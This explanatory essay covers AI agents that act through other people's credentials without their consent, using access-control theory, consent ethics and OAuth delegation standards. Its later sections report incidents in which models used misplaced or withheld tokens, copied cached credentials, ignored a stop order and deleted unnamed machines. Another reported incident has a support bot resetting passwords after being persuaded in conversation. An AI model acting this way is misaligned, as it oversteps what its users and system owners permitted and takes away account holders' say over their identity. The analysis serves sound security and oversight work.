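# AI agents that gain access through a person's identity without that person's consent

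## Proving who someone is and having their agreement

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that uses tools to carry out a task. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages and makes requests to other computer systems. Most of those systems require proof of identity first, which the agent supplies with a credential such as a password, a digital key or a fingerprint match. Very often the identity is a person's. In ordinary use, that person has set up the agent and knows roughly what it does in their name. In a number of publicly documented cases from 2025 and 2026, however, agents used credentials without their owners' consent and got into accounts and systems because the credentials were genuine.

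A password is easier to pass to someone else than a fingerprint, and a bearer token is easier still, because it is a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. Programs rely on tokens so that people don't have to type a password for every request, which is why a computer used for writing software may well have several stored on it. A login also opens a session, a period in which the system accepts requests without asking for proof again, so anything that acts during the session does so under the name of the person who logged in.

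Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them away from other systems. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but it does not separate credentials whose owners have agreed to their use from those whose owners have not. Security engineers call it privilege escalation when a user or program gains more access than it was given. An agent can do this without exploiting a software flaw, by using the token of someone who has more access.

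### Authentication, authorisation and the "speaks for" relation

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the model on which most computer security rests. Each file, device or other object has a guard that examines every request for it. Authentication is finding out where the request came from, and it answers the question "Who said this?" Authorisation is applying a rule about who may do what, and it answers "Who is trusted to access this?" Neither question covers consent, which is whether the person whose name the request carries agreed to it.

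People reach a computer only through keystrokes, wires and encrypted messages, which the system has to attribute to someone. Lampson and colleagues do this with a relation called "speaks for", written as an arrow. If A ⇒ B, then from "A says s" one may conclude "B says s", where s is any request or assertion and A and B can be people, machines or keys. A second rule, the handoff axiom, lets people set up such relations themselves: if B says that A speaks for B, then A does speak for B. "B says s" means only that the system can proceed as though B had uttered s, even though B may be absent and may never have seen it.

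An invented example shows what follows. Ana and Ben write software for the same company. Ana asks an agent to submit a code change to the company's repository, the central store of its code. Her own token does not allow submissions to that part of the code. The machine on which the agent runs also holds a token of Ben's, which does. The agent sends the change with Ben's token and the repository accepts it. Ana is the instructing user, the person who gave the agent its task. Ben is the account holder, the person whose identity the credential stands for. The company is the system owner, entitled to decide who may use the repository. In the 1992 notation the check runs like this:

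1. Some months ago Ben logged in and created the token. That amounts to "Ben says (token ⇒ Ben)", and by the handoff axiom the repository software treats token ⇒ Ben as true from then on.
2. A request arrives with the token attached, so the token says "submit this change".
3. It follows that Ben says "submit this change".
4. The access rule lists Ben among the people who may submit. The software accepts the change and enters his name in the log.

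Step 1 is the only step that involves Ben's consent, and all he agreed to there was the creation of a token. The later steps depend on the token's characters and a list of names. The repository receives the same string whether Ben has asked Ana to use his token or is asleep, so no processing of that string, however careful, can distinguish the two cases.

The theory accounts for this. Lampson and colleagues say that a channel secured by a shared key speaks for everyone who knows the key, and they treat the secrecy of keys as an assumption that the theory cannot prove. The same applies to a bearer token. "This token speaks for Ben" is accurate while only Ben holds the token. Once Ana's agent can read a copy, the token speaks for Ben, Ana's agent, or anyone else with free access to the machine where the copy is stored.

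Engineers can limit the problem. In the 1992 system, delegations expired after about 30 minutes, and a workstation erased its session key at logout so that it could not keep acting for a user who had left. The same paper mentions weaker relations that let a key speak for someone only in requests to read a file. Technical standards also distinguish delegation, in which the agent remains visible as a separate actor, from impersonation, in which it does not. All of these measures reduce what others can do in Ben's name or make it easier to trace. However, a successful check still doesn't show whether Ben wanted an action that the token permits.

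### What it takes to agree

The most developed account of agreement comes from medicine. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, set four conditions for informed consent. The patient must substantially understand the proposal, be substantially free of control by others, act intentionally, and authorise the professional to go ahead. (Authorising here is something that a person does, and has nothing to do with the access check of the same name.)

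The last condition, authorisation, is the most demanding. A patient can go along with a doctor's plan, as a child submits to punishment from a school principal, without giving permission for anything. Faden and Beauchamp call this assent. To authorise is to use one's own right or power to give somebody else the right to act, and to take on some responsibility for what they then do. A person can authorise broadly, by laying down general guidelines, or narrowly, for a single procedure. Disclosure is not part of the concept. A physician who undergoes an operation may understand it without a briefing, and by the same reasoning Ben does not need to have his own token explained to him.

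They also describe a second sense of the term, "effective" consent, which means only that somebody has satisfied an institution's rules. Either kind of consent can exist without the other. A nineteen-year-old who thinks hard and decides to give her twin sister a kidney has authorised the operation, but her consent is not effective where the legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute they cite, a signed form counts as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even when the patient did not. Pressing a button marked "create token" or "allow" is effective consent, but it may or may not record an authorisation.

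Two cautions apply to extending this medical account of consent to computer accounts. First, Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research. They allow that it could be stretched to cover everyday acts such as hiring a (human) agent, but deny that any significant document has used it that way. Second, *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) offers a rival to their standard and disputes that consent to clinical research must be an autonomous authorisation to be valid. Neither point matters much here, because the example needs only the idea that agreement is a person's own act and has a particular content.

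Most of the problems concern what the person consented to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as one party agreeing to another's doing something, under a certain description of it. So showing that Ben "agreed to the token" is never enough. Four versions of the story differ only in what he agreed to.

In one case, Ben told Ana yesterday that her agent could use his token for this change while she waits for better access of her own. He knew what the change was and nobody pressured him, so he actually consented and has no complaint.

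In another case, Ben left the token on the machine so that a nightly job could read the code and test it. He authorised only reading for tests, but the token also permits submissions, either because Ben selected a broader permission than he needed or because the service offered no narrower one. The set of actions a credential permits is its grant scope, and here it is wider than what Ben agreed to. An agent that uses the grant scope to decide what it may do will exceed that agreement.

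Suppose Ben never agreed to let an agent use his token, but he is an obliging colleague who has lent it before and would have said yes if asked. Or suppose he had forgotten the token was on the machine and didn't know that agents ran there, and we can't tell what he would have said.

The repository's log has the same entry in all four. To tell them apart, or to judge any real case, one has to ask about things that the log leaves out:

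- Whose identity did the system see? Ben's, every time. If the change turns out to be faulty, the investigation will begin with him.
- What had that person agreed to? The answer has to name an act. "He created the token" is not an answer.
- What had the instructing user asked for? Ana asked for a submission and did not mention Ben's token. Asking for a result is not asking for every possible means to it. Had she told the agent to use the token, more of the blame would be hers, but she would still have been lending out something that belonged to Ben.
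- What had the system owner permitted? The company may forbid employees to share tokens, in which case even Ben's warmest agreement does not put the submission in order. Or it may have meant the token for the whole team and put it under Ben's name for convenience, and then his say counts for less.

A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another. In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo describes a traveller who borrows a car to catch a flight. The owner's consent releases the traveller from a duty not to take the car, but taking it might still be wrong because the owner's family has to manage without one. Similarly, Ben can waive his own objection but not the company's.

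### Implied and hypothetical consent

The obvious defence of the agent, or of Ana, is that Ben's agreement was implied, or that he would have said yes. These are separate claims. In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, which covers the American law of civil wrongs, Simons objects that courts use "implied" for practically everything short of an explicit yes. He considers actual consent, a person's own willingness to permit the conduct, the best form of consent. It can be express or inferred from behaviour. For example, a patient who turns up for an annual check-up is willing to let the doctor touch her, even if she hasn't said so. Inferred consent is real consent, but it is harder to prove because behaviour can have more than one explanation.

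According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, silence or inactivity counts as "tacit" consent only if it amounts to a morally significant choice in a clear and uncoerced choice situation. Simons borrows the example of a chair who proposes a date for the next board meeting, asks for objections and hears none. Nobody asked Ben anything. People leave tokens on machines because they forget them, so leaving one there is not a choice.

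A weaker claim is that Ben seemed to agree. Simons gives an example based on a well-known 1891 case. A ship's passenger tells a friend that she does not want a vaccination, then joins the queue and holds out her arm to the nurse. The nurse is not liable. Simons holds that the passenger has still been wronged, and that the law merely protects someone who relied on reasonable appearances. A note beside Ben's token reading "for team use" might make it reasonable to think he agreed. The fact that the token works does not, because it would work just as well if Ben had stolen it from someone else.

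A person can also consent without the other party knowing it. An escape artist announces that anyone may punch him in the stomach, and an envious magician who has not heard the announcement walks up and punches him. On Simons's view, the magician behaved badly but did not commit battery, because the victim was willing. Other theorists think that consent must be communicated. Suppose Ben had told a friend that Ana was welcome to use his token, but neither Ana nor her agent had heard this. Simons's view would imply that Ben was not wronged, but that his consent did not make the agent's conduct any better. It helps to consider separately whether the account holder has a grievance and whether the agent had any grounds for going ahead.

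Hypothetical consent is even further from actual consent. Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), wrote of a hypothetical contract that "it is no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday I would have sold you my painting for $100, not knowing what it was worth. On Tuesday I learn its value. You cannot make me sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday. I may have had good reasons to agree to something, and these may also be good reasons to do it without my agreement, but then the reasons are the justification and the hypothetical agreement adds nothing.

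Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, takes seriously two objections to relying on what someone would have agreed to. The first is that consent is a power that has an effect only when someone exercises it. The second is that if an unconscious patient would have accepted a transfusion because she wants to live, her wanting to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself. Enoch answers the second objection by comparing her with an unconscious Christian Scientist whose faith forbids transfusions. Surviving may be equally good for both, yet it clearly matters that only one of them would have consented. The doctor also doesn't need to know whether she would have consented out of love of life, fear of death or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, so the fact that she would have consented helps justify the transfusion independently of her reasons.

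What hypothetical consent can do depends on why consent matters, and Enoch separates two reasons. One is that nobody should treat people in ways that go against their deepest commitments, and hypothetical consent can sometimes serve this purpose. The other is sovereignty, having the last say over what is one's own. If Enoch asks his daughter for the salt and she withholds it for the sake of his health, she is hardly violating his deepest commitments, but the decision was his to make. He can still object to this, whatever he would have decided under other conditions.

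The use of someone's name at work seems to be mostly a matter of sovereignty. Submitting Ana's change takes away Ben's say over what the record shows as his doing, though it offends no deep conviction of his. His situation is almost exactly that of a colleague Enoch mentions in a footnote, who would gladly lend a book if asked but would resent finding it gone. Better guessing does not help much either, because an agent that might predict Ben's answers very accurately from years of his messages would still be predicting a decision he had not made.

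The case for hypothetical consent is strongest in an emergency, and even Dworkin accepts it there. If a doctor has every reason to think that a bleeding, unconscious man would accept a transfusion, the man "has lost nothing by not being consulted", because he was already inclined to accept. Joel Feinberg, a legal philosopher whom Simons quotes, gives three conditions: the evidence that the person would agree is overwhelming, there is no time to ask, and the act is needed to prevent a serious loss to that person, not merely to provide a benefit. Simons would also presume consent to small kindnesses, such as laying a sleeping bag over a companion who has fallen asleep by the fire and begun to shiver. But in his examples, too, the other person had little or no chance to answer beforehand.

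Feinberg's conditions would hold if Ben were on a long flight while a faulty program deleted months of his own work, and nobody else at the company could stop it in time, but his token could. Using the token only to stop the program would then be easy to defend. Ana's code change is very different, because Ben can be reached by message, waiting for his reply would take an afternoon at most, and the benefit goes to Ana.

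## Lending authority to an agent: delegation and its limits

People often want an agent to act for them. Ben, for example, may want one to read the company's code every night and run the tests, the job he had in mind when he left his token on the machine. He can give the agent very different amounts of authority, depending on how he delegates: he can share his password, let the agent use a browser where he is already logged in, or have the company's systems issue the agent its own token.

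### Passwords, sessions and tokens

Of the ways to delegate access, sharing a password gives away the most. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with giving one to an outside application. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gains far more access than it needs, and the account holder cannot set a time limit. The only way to revoke one application's access is to change the password, which locks out all the others too. A break-in at any of them exposes the password and everything it protects.

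With a shared browser session, Ben logs in himself and the agent takes over the mouse and keyboard. The agent doesn't need to know his password, and its access ends when the session does. Until then, it can do nearly everything Ben could do in the same browser, and the service usually can't reliably distinguish his clicks from the agent's. Some services require the password again before a large payment or a change to security settings, but most online actions need no second check.

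The usual way to issue a limited token is OAuth 2.0, a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs a customer's photos. She doesn't give the printer the password to her photo account. She logs in with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printer a token for the photos. In Ben's case it would go like this:

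1. The agent's software opens a page of the company's authorisation server, the machine that issues tokens, in Ben's browser. The request contains the software's registered name and the scope it wants, in this case reading code.
2. Ben logs in on that page. His password goes to the server and never reaches the agent.
3. The server displays a consent screen with the name of the software and the access it has requested. Ben approves.
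4. The server sends his browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code.
5. The software returns this code to the server, along with proof of its own identity, and receives an access token. It may also receive a refresh token, with which it can later fetch new access tokens of the same or narrower scope.
6. The agent attaches the access token to each request. The repository checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and then returns the files.
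7. When Ben no longer wants the arrangement, he revokes this agent's access, usually on a settings page. His password and his other applications stay as they were.

Ben gives his consent at step 3, and it is more specific than when he merely created a token. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, he now says that the token speaks for him only in requests to read code. If the agent tries to use it to submit a change, the repository rejects the request. This would prevent the case in which Ben agreed to reading but the token also permitted submissions, provided that the company offers such a narrow scope and the agent's developer requests it. Ben can often only accept or reject what the screen offers, and how well people understand such screens is a separate problem.

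| What Ben hands over | What the agent can do | How Ben takes it back |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Everything the account allows, until the password changes | Change the password, which cuts off every other program that uses it |
| Logged-in browser session | Nearly everything the account allows, until the session ends | Log out |
| OAuth token | What the grant scope permits, until the token expires | Revoke this agent's access |

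Revocation is less immediate than the table suggests. Some access tokens contain the details of the approval in signed form, so a repository can verify them without contacting the authorisation server. Such a token may keep working until it expires, even after Ben has withdrawn his approval. It is also usually a bearer token, which anyone holding it can use, so a stolen copy may keep working until then as well. Giving tokens short lifetimes limits both problems.

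A printing service does much the same thing with everybody's photos, so a customer who approves "view photos" can guess what will happen next. An agent built on a language model chooses its actions as it goes along, a difference there was no reason to consider in the 2012 design. The scope shows Ben the outer limit of what the agent may do, but gives him much less idea of what to expect within that limit.

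### Acting for someone and acting as someone

Suppose the agent now needs to call a second system on Ben's behalf. It can exchange its token for a new one under RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. The standard distinguishes between impersonation and delegation, either of which the new token can express. Under impersonation, the agent receives Ben's rights within some limits, and the second system cannot distinguish the agent from Ben. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token makes explicit that the agent is acting for him.

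A delegation token for Ben's agent could have these contents:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://code.company.example",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "code:read",
  "sub": "ben@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "test-agent@company.example" }
}
```

The first two lines identify the server that issued the token and the system that should accept it. "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970 (here, noon UTC on 5 December 2026). "sub" (subject) is the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (actor) is the agent itself. Without "act", this would be an impersonation token. The repository would process the same requests with the same rights, but its log would contain only Ben's name.

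Impersonation is also the default for an agent. To obtain a delegation token, an application has to send the authorisation server two tokens, one for the person and one for the actor. Jones and colleagues point out that delegation is impossible if the application sends only the person's token.

"OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange" defines one more entry, "may_act", which identifies in advance who may act for the subject. Ben's token could list his testing agent there. If Ana's agent then tried to exchange Ben's token for a new one, an authorisation server that checked the entry would refuse. But the entry doesn't help if Ana's agent skips the exchange and presents Ben's original token to the repository, as it did in the first version of the story.

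People outside the system can also mistake an agent for the account holder. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto-based reviewer of consumer technology, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a sale, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Meta's systems could presumably tell that Muse had written the message, but the buyer could not.

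Robb had consented to an agent handling the sale. A delegation token would have made the agent's part easier to trace, but it would still have permitted the same message. The token's "act" entry identifies who acted. Whether the account holder agreed to this particular act depends on the scope, and ordinary scopes cover broad categories of action.

### Approving one action at a time

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, allows finer control by letting an application describe precisely what it wants to do. Its running example is a bank transfer of 123.50 euros to "Merchant A", with the recipient's account number. The authorisation server shows these details to the account holder and, if she agrees, issues a token valid for this payment. The server and the bank's payment system together enforce the terms. Ben could similarly approve the submission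 of one particular change to one particular directory, which is a narrow authorisation in Faden and Beauchamp's terms.

If an application lists "read" and "write" as actions and "contacts" and "photos" as data in one object, it is requesting all four combinations. A developer who only wants to read contacts and change photos has to send two separate objects. Combining them is an easy mistake, and it results in a broader grant than anyone intended.

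A bigger difficulty for agents is that each service defines its own request types. Permission to write may include permission to read on one service but not on another. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore offer no standard way to decide whether an arbitrary request falls within what the person approved in an earlier one. Applications also have no standard way to look up what an unfamiliar request type means. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes machine-readable descriptions for this purpose. Until services adopt something similar, developers have to agree with each service beforehand on what its request types mean. That is workable for a shopping site and its bank, but much less so for an agent that may meet a new service every hour.

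All this assumes that the account holder is sitting at a browser. Ben's agent runs at night, and when Ana's agent needs his approval he is at another desk or at lunch. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure, usually called CIBA, for cases where the person who must approve is not the one operating the application. It was designed for settings such as bank counters, call centres and payment terminals. The application sends the login server a request that identifies the person, for example by email address or phone number. The server immediately returns a reference number and contacts the person on their own device, often a smartphone, where they log in and approve or refuse. Meanwhile, the application checks back at intervals ("poll"), waits for a notification that the result is ready ("ping"), or waits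 for the server to deliver the tokens directly ("push").

An application can send the detailed requests defined in RFC 9396 through this channel. Ana's agent could then ask Ben for permission, which it never did in the original example. His phone would display the change and the repository, and if he agreed, the agent would receive a token for that submission only.

The procedure is still an imperfect fit for agents. To stop people from approving the wrong request, Fernandez and colleagues allow for a short "binding message" that appears both on the phone and on the terminal where the transaction began. A customer at a till can compare the two, but Ben has only his phone to look at, because the request began in a program that Ana started. An agent may also make hundreds of requests in a night, and nobody will inspect hundreds of messages on a phone. It is sensible to keep such approvals for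 a few serious actions and cover the rest with a broader grant, but somebody then has to decide in advance which actions are serious.

### The confused deputy

An agent may also use its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His deputy was a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, on a commercial computer system with many users. The system's operators had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, but the same directory also held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file, then let it overwrite the billing records.

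The user had no right to touch those records, but the compiler never exceeded its own permissions. It held authority from both its operators and its user, and could not keep track of which it was using. The file name specified where to write, but not whose authority to use.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a thing and grants permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output in a certain file has to pass the compiler a capability for that file, so a user without one for the billing file can't direct output there. The compiler uses its own capability for the statistics and the user's for the output, so it never has to determine who is entitled to what.

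In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) discuss two modern descendants of capabilities, the token formats macaroons and Biscuit. Any holder can add restrictions to such a token before passing it on, but no holder can remove them. An agent could therefore give a helper program a copy of its token that works for only one file. The scheme assumes, however, that programs receive capabilities because somebody meant to pass them on. If Ben left a capability where Ana's agent could find it, the agent could use it just as it used his bearer token, unless the capability was also tied to a particular holder.

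Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the problem as a condition that one can check. They collect all permissions in a set R of pairs. If the pair (x, y) is in R, then x has permission to access or influence y, where x and y may be people, programs or databases. An agent that accesses some target on the instructions of an authenticated user is a confused deputy when

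(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In their example, an employee asks the company's agent to "show me all employee salaries". She has logged in properly, so her identity is not in doubt. R does not contain the pair (employee, HR database), but it does contain (agent, HR database), because the agent needs the database for administrative tasks. Both halves of the condition therefore hold, and if the agent runs the query, the employee gets all her colleagues' salaries. If the head of payroll makes the same request, the first half fails because she has her own permission for the database, and the agent is only doing its job. If the agent had no permission for the database, the second half would fail and the query would produce an error.

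The remedy is for the agent to use the user's permissions instead of its own. A check based only on the agent's credentials or the wording of the request cannot distinguish an ordinary employee from the head of payroll.

Siu and colleagues classify the salary case as a failure of "source authorisation", the requirement that instructions come from an authenticated source. That seems wrong by their own formula, since the employee is authenticated. The query does fail their full definition of a secure action, but it violates a different requirement, "data isolation", because it sends the employee's input to a database that she has no permission to access.

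Whether Ana's agent is a confused deputy depends on what R records. The first half of the condition holds because Ana lacks permission to submit to that part of the repository. The second half holds if R records what the software accepts, because Ben's token gives the agent access. Siu and colleagues lean toward this reading when they compare R to the access controls of ordinary databases and operating systems. If R instead records what Ben and the company have permitted, the agent has no authority over the repository, and the condition fails. I think the second reading is more useful.

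Unlike Hardy's compiler, which misapplied authority that its operators had given it, Ana's agent picks up authority that nobody gave it. Telling the agent to act with the user's permissions helps only if it does not use Ben's token.

Much of the defensive work on agents assumes an attacker. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes mandatory access control, rules that neither the agent nor its user can override. The proposed system labels every agent, tool and database, tracks how information flows between them, and blocks an action, allows it or asks the user. None of the attacks in its security tests succeeded. But the paper assumes that agents "do not escalate privileges unless prompted by external adversarial input". Ana's story involves no attacker, and neither does a milder example from Siu and colleagues, in which a user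 asks a cooking agent to order ingredients and it also puts a new skillet in the basket because the recipe recommends one.

Rules of this kind apply whatever the agent's reason for acting, so they would probably stop some unprompted escalation too, though the tests don't measure how much. Ji and colleagues' definition of escalation is also a poor guide to consent. It covers any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. Taken literally, it could exclude what Ana's agent did, if using Ben's token was the only way to get her change in.

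### The incident at Meta

In March 2026 VentureBeat applied the term "confused deputy" to a security incident at Meta. The published facts fit it badly.

A Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The advice was inaccurate, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), and an employee acted on it. For almost two hours, Meta staff could access company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The Information first reported the incident, using internal communications and an incident report.

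*Meta AI agent's instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees* (Down, 2026) reports that the employee who asked the question also carried out the agent's advice. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that this employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Meta has an interest in describing the incident this way, but the other reports agree on the sequence of events. Meta also said that no user data was mishandled, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company found no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

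The agent wrote a post, and a human changed the system. Siu and colleagues' condition requires the agent to reach a target on behalf of someone who could not reach it. Neither the forum nor the exposed data meets this condition. The agent did reach the forum, but Meta's engineers can presumably post there themselves, and according to Meta, the agent did not touch the data.

VentureBeat argues that the agent held valid credentials and passed every identity check, and that nothing after those checks could distinguish an approved action from an unapproved one. This fairly describes the unapproved post, but it also applies to practically every mistake a logged-in program can make. VentureBeat also acknowledges that no forensic account of the incident is public before comparing four security vendors' products. If anyone at Meta resembled Hardy's compiler, it was the employee, who had the authority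 to change the system and, by using it, opened data to people who weren't entitled to it. Even that comparison is imperfect, because none of those people had asked for the data.

A support bot for Instagram, also Meta's, is a much better example. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) recounts that the bot had the authority to reset passwords and used it for people who had no right to the accounts and had only been convincing in conversation.

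### Proposals for agent identity

Most current proposals build on OAuth. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues suggested that an agent should carry credentials for its user and for itself, and a delegation token that links the two and sets limits. Later that year, an OpenID Foundation paper edited by South found existing standards adequate for an agent inside a single organisation but much weaker when agents work across organisations or delegate to one another. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on applying identity standards to software agents.

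The IETF's work on delegation is at the draft stage. Individuals can submit these drafts, which carry no official endorsement. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way for different kinds of token to represent an agent and its user, and to indicate what kind of actor is involved. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that pass work to other agents. RFC 8693 allows a token to list earlier actors, but has no common rules for preserving or validating that list from one exchange to the next.

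Dantuluri and Sundi try to measure how far practice has progressed toward a demanding standard. An agent must not be able to exceed the authority that somebody explicitly delegated to it, even if an attacker controls everything the language model produces. This standard avoids the assumption that Ji and colleagues make. A limit that holds against a fully hijacked agent also holds against one that goes wrong by itself.

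They derive eight requirements from this. Among other things, each act of delegation should only be able to narrow authority, a token should be useless to anyone but its proper holder, and the language model should have no part in deciding what is allowed. They then examined three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none met any of the eight by default. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, and its out-of-scope actions went through; for the other two they inspected the code. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, did better in theory because its tokens are short-lived and tied to one server, but it has no mechanism for narrowing authority each time one agent delegates to another. None of the toolkits is presented as an authorisation system, so the finding is about what developers get if they add nothing.

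The two researchers also built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools and checks every request. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent holding an ordinary bearer token could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment. With the broker, it could perform 1.5 on average. The size of that gap means little because the researchers chose the size of the environment. The broker's figure, however, depends on the task and would stay the same in a larger company. They tested the broker without a live language model. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles.

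### What better tokens leave open

However tokens are designed, people will tend to grant an agent the access it needs to do what they want done. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave an agent access to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. By her account, which VentureBeat could not verify, it started deleting messages and continued after she ordered it to stop. She said the agent had lost her instruction because its working memory was limited. A model can fail to follow an instruction, whereas a read-only token would have made deletion impossible. But an agent with read-only access can't clear out an inbox, which is the sort of chore people want to delegate.

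Robb's grant of authority would have been even harder to write down. He wanted the keyboard sold, and a seller eventually has to tell the buyer where to collect it. The problem was that the agent gave this buyer the address that night, when Robb didn't know anyone was coming. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher whom Grantham-Philips quotes, says the risk "depends on which keys you hand over", but it also depends on how the agent uses the access it needs.

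A chain of agents moves further from the person's original consent. Suppose Ben's testing agent delegates failure analysis to a second agent, which delegates to a third. Under RFC 8693, a system that receives the third agent's token must base its access decision on Ben and the third agent, which is the current actor, and treat the agents in between as "informational only". Cancelling the first token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that other agents obtained from it, because the RFC leaves that to each implementation. A broker that narrows authority at every step and passes on revocations would solve much of this. It could prove that the third agent's authority goes back to Ben, but not that Ben had ever heard of that agent or would have wanted it to see the code.

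An agent may also be able to use other people's credentials. Ana could follow every recommendation here, with a delegation token in her agent's name, a scope that covers one repository and a prompt on her phone for anything serious, and Ben's old token would still be on the same machine. Binding tokens to their proper holder helps, because a copied token then fails without a secret that only the right program has. But in Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, a stolen token still worked when the attacker could also present the victim program's identity. If Ana's agent and Ben's nightly job run on one machine under one identity, the agent already has that identity. The broker can refuse only the requests that pass through it, so if the repository also accepts direct connections, Ben's token will keep working there until it expires or somebody revokes it.

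## Credentials found during ordinary work

Something very like the story of Ana and Ben happened at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic let its staff use early versions for everyday work. One employee asked the model to open a pull request, a proposal to add a change to a repository, on the code-hosting service GitHub. The model was not logged in. It could have asked the employee to log in, but it searched for a credential instead, found a GitHub token that somebody had misplaced on an internal system, and used that. The model was aware that the token belonged to a different user, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and observed failures.)

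The model used a colleague's misplaced token to open the pull request, so GitHub listed the colleague as the author. As far as anyone can tell, the colleague had agreed only to the token's creation, and misplacing it did not give anyone permission to use it. The employee had asked for a pull request without specifying how the model should create it. The company, as system owner, calls the model's conduct irresponsible. The likely damage was small, since a pull request changes nothing until somebody accepts it. But reviewers rely on the author's name, and a rule that someone other than the author must approve every change fails when the wrong author is listed.

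In the same trial, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, on the computer where it was running, and used it to ask a help bot a question in a public channel. The message came from the account of the employee who had set the task. Somebody had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, but Anthropic still lists the case as irresponsible. It's unclear whether those permissions covered posting under the employee's name in front of colleagues. The company had presumably set up the bot to answer employees' questions, so the question itself was appropriate, and any wrong to the employee was mild.

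### Access that nobody had given

In April 2026 Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that earlier versions, in internal use, obtained credentials that the company had intentionally withheld from the model. These were for messaging services, source control (the systems that store code) and Anthropic's own API, the interface through which programs use its models. Occasionally the model tried to get around an obstacle even after the software it was running in had expressly warned it not to. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds, nearly all of them with earlier versions.

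Anthropic doesn't say whose credentials these were or whether they belonged to people, since companies also issue credentials to programs, so it is also unknown what the account holders had agreed to. The users had set ordinary tasks, and Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete them and had no hidden goal. The system owner, however, had clearly decided against the access.

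OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user at OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in the summer of 2026, to keep a pipeline running. When a job on a remote machine could not read its files in cloud storage, the model looked for cached credentials, which software stores so that people don't have to log in each time, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job. The user had not authorised it to find credentials or move them between machines.

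OpenAI doesn't identify the account holder either. If the credentials were the user's own, the job accessed the storage service under the right person's identity, and that person wanted it to run. The problem would then be that a copy on a second machine lets more people and programs act in the user's name, and may stay there long after the job has finished. Someone who would gladly have logged in on the remote machine could still object to that. If the credentials belonged to a colleague, the model copied them to a machine that the colleague may never have used. It is not public whether OpenAI's rules allowed credentials on the remote machine, but the company presents the incident as misaligned behaviour.

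### Reading silence as permission

OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its habit of reading instructions too permissively, assuming actions are allowed "unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". Access-control software normally does the opposite and refuses whatever nobody has granted. Instructions between people fall between the two. The user who wanted the pipeline kept running no doubt expected the model to restart things and adjust settings without being told, and would never have thought to mention cached credentials.

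In another incident from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorised a model to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find machines with those names, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them, which may have destroyed someone's unsaved work. The user had not explicitly ruled out deleting other machines, but few people would.

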